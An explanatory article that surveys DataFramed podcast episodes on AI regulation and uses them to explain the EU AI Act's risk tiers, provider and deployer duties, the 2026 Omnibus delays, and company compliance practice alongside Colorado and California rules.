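# Richie Cotton's DataFramed episodes on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

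## Which DataFramed episodes discuss AI regulation?

DataFramed is a podcast about data and artificial intelligence from DataCamp, a company that sells training in both. Richie Cotton and Adel Nehme co-host it. They had published more than 150 episodes by March 2024, according to *Richie Cotton, Data Scientist & Co-host of the DataFramed podcast* (Turchin, 2024), and the episode numbering had reached 378 by September 2026. Twelve episodes between the winter of 2023–24 and March 2026 discuss AI regulation, most of them as part of a broader conversation.

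Of the laws discussed, the EU AI Act comes up most often. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in spring 2024. It took effect on 1 August that year, though its duties apply in stages. The Act regulates AI largely by how dangerous its use is. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring or school admission, and places few or none on most everyday software.

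Only one of the twelve episodes is entirely about the Act. Nehme hosted it instead of Cotton, in November 2024, and interviewed Dan Nechita, who had led the technical negotiations on the law for the European Parliament. In the episodes Cotton hosted, the Act comes up in a few exchanges.

| Episode | Date | Guest | Host | Regulatory question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Winter 2023–24 | Ebert | Cotton | How regulation affects trust in AI and its adoption |
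| 186 | March 2024 | Bremmer and Viveros | Cotton | What the United Nations can do to govern AI |
| 210 | May 2024 | Schneier | Cotton | Whether trust in AI depends on government rules |
| 237 | August 2024 | Mayer-Schönberger | Cotton | What makes a good guardrail |
| 265 | November 2024 | Nechita | Nehme | What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom |
| 276 | Winter 2024–25 | DiCarlo | Cotton | International rules for the gravest risks |
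| 336 | December 2025 | Wilcox | Cotton | AI rules, within a wider conversation |
| 338 | December 2025 | Brannon | Cotton | How a company governs its own use of AI |
| 344 | February 2026 | Bonime-Blanc | Cotton | How leaders should oversee AI |
| 348 | March 2026 | Epling | Cotton | Compliance and how to show it |
| 349 | March 2026 | Christiaens | Cotton | Governance of data and AI together |
| 350 | March 2026 | Kozlovski | Cotton | AI rules, within a wider conversation |

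### From public policy to company practice

The early guests are mostly people who study or make public policy. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Jimena Viveros, a lawyer, sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI when they recorded *#186 How the UN is Driving Global AI Governance*. DataCamp's description of that episode starts from the premise that AI needs guardrails and government regulation soon, because a profit-driven industry has done most of the work so far and may widen inequality. The open question is who should write the rules. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, came on two months later.

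Alexandra Ebert works on public policy for privacy and AI and is also Chief Trust Officer at MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data company. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that mimic the patterns of real ones without copying any real person's details. DataCamp lists "AI regulation and adoption" as one of about nine topics in DataFramed's *#173 Building Trustworthy AI with Alexandra Ebert*, alongside fairness, privacy, explainability and the benefits of synthetic data. The episode runs for 50 minutes, so regulation would get five or six minutes if the time were divided evenly.

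Viktor Mayer-Schönberger is Professor of Internet Governance and Regulation at Oxford, but the topics DataCamp lists for his DataFramed episode, *#237 Guardrails for the Future of AI with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger*, are mainly about how people make decisions. They include life-or-death choices, cognitive bias, uncertainty, and the design of guardrails in business and elsewhere. A guardrail in this sense is anything that steers a decision without making it, such as a statute, a company rule, or a professional habit. The episode is an indirect way to learn about the EU AI Act.

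The topic list for DataFramed's *#276 Why Getting AI Ethics Right Really Matters with Christopher DiCarlo* includes international regulation and existential risk, the possibility that powerful AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. DiCarlo is a philosopher at the University of Toronto and an ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Existential risk is far removed from the questions a company lawyer would have about the EU AI Act, which mostly deals with particular products and uses.

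Most of a year after DiCarlo's episode, six of the twelve episodes appear within about four months, and companies' perspectives become more prominent. Blake Brannon is from OneTrust, Jeremy Epling from Vanta and Stijn Christiaens from Collibra, which all sell software for governance or compliance. Andrea Bonime-Blanc, who advises boards and executives on risk, is more like the earlier guests. The 28 episodes between Kozlovski's and September 2026 may include other conversations about law or compliance.

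The date of an episode affects how far a reader can rely on its guest's remarks about the Act. Bremmer and Viveros appeared in the month the European Parliament voted for it, and Schneier in the month the Council gave final approval. They and Ebert could not speak from experience about how companies operate under the law, because no company was yet subject to it. Nechita appeared roughly three months after it entered into force, before any of its main duties applied. Guests in 2025 and 2026 had more information to draw on, but fewer of them had worked on public policy.

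### Cotton as an interviewer

Cotton's background is in mathematics. He has degrees from the universities of Warwick and York, taught school for a few months, and worked as a data scientist on chemical health and safety at a British government laboratory. He also wrote *Learning R*, a textbook on the statistical programming language R. He has been at DataCamp for about ten years and now hosts the podcast and runs the webinar programme.

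Cotton likes to open with a guest's story of AI going wrong, so listeners have a concrete harm in mind before anyone mentions rules. He often goes on to ask what counts as high risk. The EU AI Act lists the uses it covers under that phrase, but businesses can use it loosely for anything that might embarrass them, so two guests can give different answers without contradicting each other. He asks guests from companies how the people responsible for AI governance (the rules, roles and checks that determine which AI a firm uses and how) can avoid becoming the team that turns everything down. He also asks whether rules should be national or global.

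These questions are useful for drawing out advice, but less useful for testing whether the advice is needed. Asking how a governance team can be less obstructive assumes that a company should have one. Similarly, asking whether rules should be national or global leaves out people who want neither.

Cotton can seem to restate guests' answers more often than he disputes them, which fits how he describes his job. In June 2026 he told Reddy, in *Richie Cotton, Senior Data Evangelist, DataCamp*, that his task is to make people less terrified of data and AI and happier to learn about them, and that he prefers the label "connector" to "influencer". This doesn't establish how often he pushes back. Teachers also restate technical answers in plain words to check that the class has followed, and a guest who hears a bad paraphrase can correct it. Still, when a claim goes unchallenged on DataFramed, the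 episode doesn't show whether it would withstand a challenge.

Dave Reddy, who runs the media and influencer practice at the agency Big Valley Marketing, asked Cotton whether anything about AI should slow down. Cotton said he was in favour of regulation in general and thought this might come from his years in government work. He said many people tell him that rules hold back innovation, and he agrees up to a point. But when he questions them, they concede that the really dangerous uses need rules, then add others, and before long "they end up reinventing" the EU AI Act. He wants the law to discourage AI that kills people, feeds authoritarianism or has a bad influence on society. Reddy then asked him to choose between an American model of doing whatever you want and a European one of slowing down a little. Cotton chose the European model and explained the difference by history, saying that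 Europe had authoritarian governments in the twentieth century and the United States has not had quite the same experience.

He is not pessimistic about AI, which he compared to aeroplanes. He thinks aeroplanes are a force for good on balance, even though they brought new ways to die and a good deal of environmental harm.

Cotton's story about the critics is a good one, and it is fair to the Act's basic plan, which puts the strictest rules on the uses its drafters thought most dangerous. But a person can accept that dangerous uses need rules and still think that the Act's list is too broad, or that its paperwork costs more than it is worth, and the story doesn't address either objection. It does help explain Cotton's questions, because somebody who already thinks the European approach is sensible will naturally spend more time on how to carry it out than on whether to have it.

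### Reading the transcripts

DataCamp publishes transcripts of the show, which are the easiest way to find out what a guest argued. But they leave out some numbers, garble technical terms, and occasionally attribute one speaker's words to the other, which makes them unreliable for the details that matter most in a legal discussion.

The transcript of Reddy's interview with Cotton, on a different podcast, has similar faults. It renders the EU AI Act as the "EUAI Act" and the name of DataCamp's chief executive, Jonathan Cornelissen, as "Joe Gunlison". "The government of the Borgia" seems to be the government laboratory where Cotton used to work. A reader who knows the subject can correct these mistakes, but the wrong attributions are harder to catch. The transcript puts Cotton's statement that he favours regulation in Reddy's turn, along with his estimate that DataCamp has close to 20 million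 users. It also places a remark about a European who likes the American model at the end of one of Cotton's answers, just after he has chosen the European one. The remark makes better sense as Reddy's reply.

Transcript errors matter more in an episode about the AI Act than in one about careers. Much of the law consists of dates, thresholds and fines, and it gives "providers" (who develop an AI system and put it on the market) different duties from "deployers" (who use one in their own work). One wrong word can make a duty appear to fall on the wrong company. The text of the law is therefore the better authority for any figure or legal term, and a transcript is safer as evidence of a guest's general position.

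DataCamp also publishes a list of "key takeaways" with its episodes. The company writes these summaries in its own words, and summaries of this kind tend to leave out a guest's hesitations.

### Who gains from the conversation

DataCamp has courses to sell to nearly everyone who listens. Turchin reported in 2024 that over 2,500 companies had used it to train their data staff, among them four in five of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Cotton told Reddy that the first customers, after the company started in 2013, already worked with data, but that since ChatGPT the audience has become everyone: "you've got to learn about this stuff or you fall behind". He also said that he does his own work in the hope that listeners will get excited and take some courses.

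Some of those courses cover the same subjects as the episodes. Nechita teaches one on the EU AI Act for DataCamp. The description of Ebert's episode announced a forthcoming course by her and linked to a course on AI ethics and to her employer's website. The Act as passed also requires companies to see that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, so a training company has a direct interest in businesses taking the Act seriously. DataCamp is also a heavy buyer of AI. Cotton says it is among the thousand largest users of Claude, the model made by Anthropic, a developer to which the Act applies.

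The guests have commercial interests. OneTrust, Vanta and Collibra benefit when executives believe that compliance is difficult, continuous and best done with software, and MOSTLY AI benefits when they worry about using real personal data. DiCarlo's episode came with a mention of his latest book, *Building a God*. Some guests reach the show through public relations. Reddy, who works in that field, told Cotton that his peers know him because he so often interviews experts from companies "that folks like me represent".

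People who sell compliance software see many companies trying to comply, which few academics do, and their commercial interest does not make their claims false. But listeners should be careful with their claims about how much governance a firm needs, how soon it needs it, and whether a spreadsheet would be enough. Nechita has a smaller commercial stake, a course, but he also has a stake in the law he explains because he helped negotiate it.

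## What does the EU AI Act require, according to one of its negotiators?

Dan Nechita describes the EU AI Act as product-safety regulation. In his conversation with Nehme, he argued that the law makes AI systems safer, that people trust safer systems and adopt them more readily, and that wider adoption brings growth. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in a similar way. Manufacturers have to show that a product meets requirements before they sell it, and public authorities can check it afterwards.

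The Act's first article supports his account of what lawmakers wanted. According to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It is not yet clear whether safer systems will lead to more adoption, because the high-risk duties do not start to apply until December 2027. Parliament and the Council have already acknowledged that late technical standards and late national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They did so in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act.

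### Four levels of risk

Nechita sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows the same four as a pyramid.

The Act bans the practices at the top, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated part of life. Since 2 December 2026 the bans also cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The company behind an ordinary image generator breaks this rule only if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

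An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety check. Or its use may be listed in the Act's third annex, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The listed uses include filtering job applications, credit scoring, pricing life insurance and watching students for cheating in exams.

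Systems in the next tier down have only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and an image generator has to mark its output as artificial. The bottom tier is everything else, such as spam filters, and the Act imposes almost no requirements on it.

### The shoe shop and the university

To find out where it stands, a company can follow Nechita's decision tree:

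1. Does the software count as AI under the Act's definition?
2. Which AI systems do we have, and what is each one for?
3. Is that use on the high-risk list?
4. If so, does an exemption apply?
5. Are we the provider or the deployer?

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* also starts with the definition and then the purpose the provider has specified for the system. The definition depends on whether software infers how to produce its output from the data it receives. A formula somebody typed into a spreadsheet doesn't do this, even if a bank uses it to reject loan applicants.

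Nechita gives the example of a prediction model that a shop uses to work out who is likely to buy shoes. The model is not high-risk there, but it becomes high-risk when somebody uses it to assign students to universities. The mathematics may be identical, but a wrong prediction about a student may change the course of their life rather than just waste an advert.

The legal text matches his account almost word for word. The list in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* includes systems intended "to determine access or admission or to assign natural persons" to educational institutions. The European Commission gives the example of software that reviews applications, transcripts and test scores to decide who is eligible for a place. Selling shoes is not on the list, but targeted job adverts are, so the shop would have a high-risk system if it used its model to choose who sees a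 vacancy for a sales assistant.

A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties only if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under the Act, that means it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A tool that only copies details from students' letters into a database might therefore qualify.

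The model that assigns students probably would not qualify for the exemption, which never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their abilities, interests or behaviour. The shoe model also profiles people, but under this part of the Act, profiling matters only when the use is already on the list.

Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt. Before selling a system, they have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and they must show the assessment to the authorities on request. This leaves much to the judgement of companies that would rather be exempt, and they have had little official help. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives 2 February 2026 as the deadline for guidelines with practical examples. These were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss'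 *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The Commission can also change the list. It may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there, but adding a ninth area would take a new law. It may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. It makes these changes by delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament would not have this veto under comitology, the procedure in which a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's drafts.

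### Providers, deployers and companies that become providers

Suppose a software company sells the student model and a university uses it. The company is the provider and has most of the obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check that its training data is suitable, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before the sale, the company must assess whether the system meets these requirements. For listed uses outside biometrics, it does this without an outside inspector. After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

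As the deployer, the university has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs, and tell students that it is using the system to make or support decisions about them.

A public university must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the model. It must describe in writing how it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, how it might harm them, and what the university will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do an assessment, although its system is high-risk. Since the Omnibus, organisations that have already assessed the same use under data protection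 law can refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts.

Nechita warned that responsibility for an AI system can pass to another organization. If a university adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

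The original provider then has to help. Under the Omnibus, this includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and a provider that refuses can be fined. But a provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put this prohibition in its terms, and a university that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway may have to document it without access to its inner workings.

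For the newest products, it can be unclear whether the purpose has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI and agents is harder to discern. Nechita's decision tree depends on a company knowing what each of its systems is for, which is much easier with a model that predicts shoe sales than with an assistant that employees use for whatever tasks come up.

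### How big is a general-purpose model?

General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend on what a model can do rather than how people use it. Nechita gave the threshold as one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That figure comes from one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles. The binding definition has no number and applies to models general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

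The European Commission has since switched to computing power. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

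They can still give different answers. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a billion parameters would therefore need about 17 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²³ operations, while one with ten billion would need about 1.7 trillion. A company that relied on Nechita's figure could believe that the rules cover a small model that is well below the current threshold.

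The new line is not strict either. Freshfields notes that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below it may be if it is versatile enough. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had identified at least 201 models that reached the line, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

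A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model seldom takes on these duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports the Commission's rule of thumb that the company does so only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Very few companies could afford that with a leading model. So the university with the adapted chatbot would be the provider of a high-risk system, while the developer of the underlying model would remain responsible for the model.

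These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, nine months after Nechita spoke, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Omnibus also made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. For those systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties.

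### The timetable then and now

The timetable is the most dated part of Nechita's account. In autumn 2025, the European Commission (2025) still gave the original dates, with a full roll-out by August 2027.

| Rules | When Nechita spoke | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but image, audio, video and text generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
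| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have started. Its main justification was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply, so without standards each company has to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means. European Parliament Research records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

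The delay will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk duties don't cover systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 can therefore remain exempt for years if its maker doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

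For smaller firms, the Omnibus mostly extends existing concessions. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already use a simplified form for technical documentation, and now somewhat larger companies, with fewer than 750 staff, can too. Simplified quality management used to be only for the very smallest businesses and is now open to most small and medium-sized ones. The somewhat larger companies also get lower maximum fines for most breaches, but not for breaking one of the bans. One with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of up to €3 million for breaking a high-risk duty, down from €15 million.

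Nechita called the AI literacy duty a best-effort obligation, which was a fair reading of the original wording. Agent Liability EU quotes it as requiring companies to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The duty is now weaker, because companies must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would have gone further and moved the duty from companies to governments and the Commission, but the final text kept it on companies. A short internal course may well be enough for staff who only use AI to draft emails.

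Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict. She is right that the high-risk list and the main duties have barely changed, so most of Nechita's explanation still applies. But another 16 months is a substantial change for a company that was preparing for August 2026.

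### Was the Act "copied all over the world"?

Nechita's claim to Nehme that the Act was being "copied all over the world" was too strong. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha describes regulators' efforts around the world as mostly ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and presents the EU's choice of binding rules as a departure from them.

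He could have pointed to some similar laws. Colorado passed one in May 2024 that also singles out high-risk systems and gives developers and deployers separate duties. South Korea's parliament passed one in December 2024, a month after the interview, that puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI. These laws make it plausible that the European approach had some influence, but two laws don't show that it influenced the whole world. Lawmakers who worry about the same uses of AI may also write similar rules without copying anyone.

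## How do guests say a company should comply?

Blake Brannon and Stijn Christiaens both advise companies to keep checking AI systems after launch, because approval beforehand is not enough. Brannon is Chief Innovation Officer at OneTrust. Christiaens co-founded Collibra and runs its data strategy and infrastructure as Chief Data Citizen.

### Too many agents for a committee

Brannon's December 2025 account suggests that volume is a bigger problem than Cotton's usual worry, a governance team that turns everything down. Companies built committees to review a few AI projects a year, and Brannon argues that such committees cannot review thousands of agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as sending emails or changing records. At ten cases a month, a committee would need more than eight years to review a thousand agents.

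Brannon would give agents default limits, monitor them continuously, and reuse past decisions for similar cases. A default limit might let any agent read the staff handbook but require approval before it opens personnel files. Monitoring would show when an agent tried to open one. If the company had already approved an agent that summarises supplier contracts for its Paris office, the Madrid office could use the same agent without a new review.

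Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. Nechita's shoe shop and university could use the same model from the same supplier, but only the university's system would be high-risk. So a company that reuses approvals needs to compare what each agent is for, what data it uses and what it can do, as well as which model it runs on.

Connecting agents can also make them riskier. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Act's exemptions don't cover a system that is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. For example, a company might approve an agent that copies qualifications from CVs into a table, and later connect it to another that picks candidates for interview. The first agent would then lose any exemption it had. A committee that reviewed each agent separately would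 miss this, and so would a system that automatically reused the first approval.

### A register of models, agents and uses

Christiaens starts with a register of the company's models, agents and uses, then sorts them by risk. The description of his March 2026 DataFramed episode, *From AI Governance to AI Enablement with Stijn Christiaens*, presents an agent register as a way to create visibility. This is a sensible place to start, since a company can't limit or monitor an agent it doesn't know about.

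Listing uses is as important as listing models. A list of models might show that the company pays for a general-purpose chatbot, but not that HR has started using it to score job candidates. For each use, it would help to record who is responsible, what data the system reads, what actions it can take, and who supplied it. A small company could keep this in a spreadsheet. In a large one, where staff create agents every day, someone would have to keep finding the new ones, and software to do this may be worth buying.

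The same episode description asks who should lead the work (legal, security, IT, data or a new AI role) and what framework a company should use to measure its progress. One free option is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a United States government agency. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible and what the rules are.
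- **Map:** work out what each system is for and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test for the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and deal with them.

A company completes much of the mapping by compiling a register. But following the framework doesn't make a company compliant with the EU AI Act, which has its own definitions, documents and deadlines.

Christiaens also warned Cotton that a completed legal checklist does nothing unless the running system follows it. For example, a company may state on a form that a recruiter checks every rejection, while its software sends rejection emails at midnight, when nobody is at work. The company would have to change the software so that it can't send a rejection until a recruiter approves it.

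### Boards and staff who object

In a February 2026 episode, Andrea Bonime-Blanc talked to Cotton about the duties of boards and chief executives. She wants companies to let staff report concerns safely and to put ethics specialists inside technical teams.

Her advice addresses a weakness in the other two approaches. Monitoring software can only detect the problems someone has set it up to detect, and a system's owner may describe it too favorably in the register. The engineer who knows that the midnight emails go out unchecked may be the only person who can tell the board. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

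Ethics specialists who sit in technical teams see a design while it is still easy to change, but they may report to the manager whose launch they would delay. They would probably need another way to raise concerns with somebody senior, which is one reason to combine this proposal with her point about safe reporting.

### Which laws apply?

Brannon said a company has to follow the EU AI Act, rules in California and Colorado, and data protection law that already covers AI. The list was sound, although the Omnibus has since delayed the Act's duties for hiring software until December 2027.

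He described Colorado's law as proposed, but the governor had signed it in May 2024, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The state had postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which drops the category of "high-risk" systems that made the first law resemble the EU's.

The new law covers technology that uses personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations, when these materially influence a "consequential decision" about somebody. Such decisions concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the main duties:

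- Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what categories of data they trained it on, its known limitations, and how a person should review its output.
- Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against somebody, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played.
- That person can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision.
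- Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible. The duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay them.

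California's rules for automated decisions, which start on the same day, are regulations under the state's existing privacy act. This fits Brannon's point that data protection law already applies to AI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that California's rules cover fewer organisations and fewer systems than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

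### When a company has to delete its model

Brannon also told Cotton about a company that had to delete a model because it had trained the model on data it should not have used. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, explained that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it developed with them (quoted in Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, 2024). If the company deleted only the data, it would still have a model trained on them.

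Brannon's story fits the case of Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that used facial recognition to group photos by who was in them. According to the FTC, Everalbum later told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, but it was already on for most of them and they could not turn it off. Only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU had a choice. The company also promised to delete users' photos if they closed their accounts, but kept them. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its facial recognition technology, and used some of that technology in services for businesses.

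Under a settlement that the FTC made final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It also had to delete the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of facial features) of everyone who had not expressly consented to them. It could keep its current customers' photos, but it had to delete any facial recognition model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos or videos.

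Everalbum is also a good example of what Christiaens warned about. Its written promises about consent and deletion were fine, but the company didn't keep them in its app. The FTC didn't need an AI law to act, because its case was that the company had deceived consumers.

A more recent case shows that the risk can come from a supplier. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai said it had deleted three million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the facial recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had accused OkCupid of breaking its own privacy policy by handing over the photos in 2014. Clarifai lost the models even though the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. A company that records the source and terms of its training data is more likely to spot such a problem before it builds a product on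 the data.

The remedy remains controversial. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces it to 2019 and argues that it is often inappropriate, particularly now that regulators and litigants also seek it for harm caused by how a model was used. Deleting a model makes most sense when the training data were the problem, as with Everalbum. If an employer misuses a sound model, stopping the misuse may be enough.

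### What counts as high risk?

Cotton asked both men what counts as high risk, and each replied with a general test instead of the Act's list. Christiaens looks at how autonomous a system is and how severe the harm could be. Brannon looks at how visible the system is, what harm it could do, and what type of data it uses.

These tests can classify a system differently from the law. An agent that can delete a company's accounting records without asking anyone is high-risk by Christiaens's test, and the company would be unwise to ignore that risk. But the agent would probably not be legally high-risk, because bookkeeping is not on the Act's list.

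Software that ranks job applicants is harder to rate. Under Christiaens's test, the rating depends partly on how the employer sets up the software. If a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking as a second opinion, the system has little autonomy, although a bad ranking could still keep somebody from getting a job. If the system automatically rejects the bottom half, it scores high on both autonomy and potential harm. Under Brannon's test, the ranking may not be very visible, since only recruiters see it, but the potential harm is serious and CVs are full of personal data. Both men would probably want a careful review, but a company that gave a lot of weight to autonomy or visibility could justify a low rating.

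The software is high-risk in both versions, even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because filtering and evaluating job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool that materially influences an employment decision can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight doesn't exempt a system from the category.

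The employer almost certainly couldn't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, even though the ranking comes before the interview and the final choice. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists some of the Commission's examples of preparatory work, including classifying documents and reorganising information, whereas a ranking shows the recruiter who looks best. The Commission also wants the exemptions read narrowly, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Even if the ranking did count as preparatory, it profiles the applicants, which rules out every exemption.

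A tool that only puts CVs into a standard layout, or sorts them by vacancy, has a much better chance. It would lose that chance if the employer made it part of a larger system that also ranked applicants.

The two American states treat the recruiter's role differently. Colorado's law applies if the ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so a recruiter who relies on the ranking to choose whom to interview is using a covered system. A rejected applicant could then correct a wrong graduation date, but not a score or prediction.

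California's rules apply only when the software substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they understand the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes would probably not meet that standard. Even when the rules apply, the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

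| Test | A recruiter properly reviews each application | The software rejects people by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Christiaens | Low autonomy, serious harm | High autonomy, serious harm |
| Brannon | Serious harm, personal data | Serious harm, personal data |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Applies if the ranking affects the outcome | Applies |
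| California, from January 2027 | Doesn't apply | Applies to businesses above a threshold |

An employer that operates in all three places could treat the software as high-risk everywhere, which would be simpler than keeping three sets of procedures. It would still need separate notices, because each law requires it to tell applicants different things.

### What compliance costs, and whether it saves time

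Brannon's complaint about committees concerns the delay that compliance causes. Reliable figures for how much money compliance costs are hard to find, even for laws that are about to start. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that Colorado's Department of Law has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. He was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, so he has a reason to stress the burden. But his complaint is fair, since the department was still consulting on a draft in late October, with a start date of 1 January. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this doesn't bind it later.

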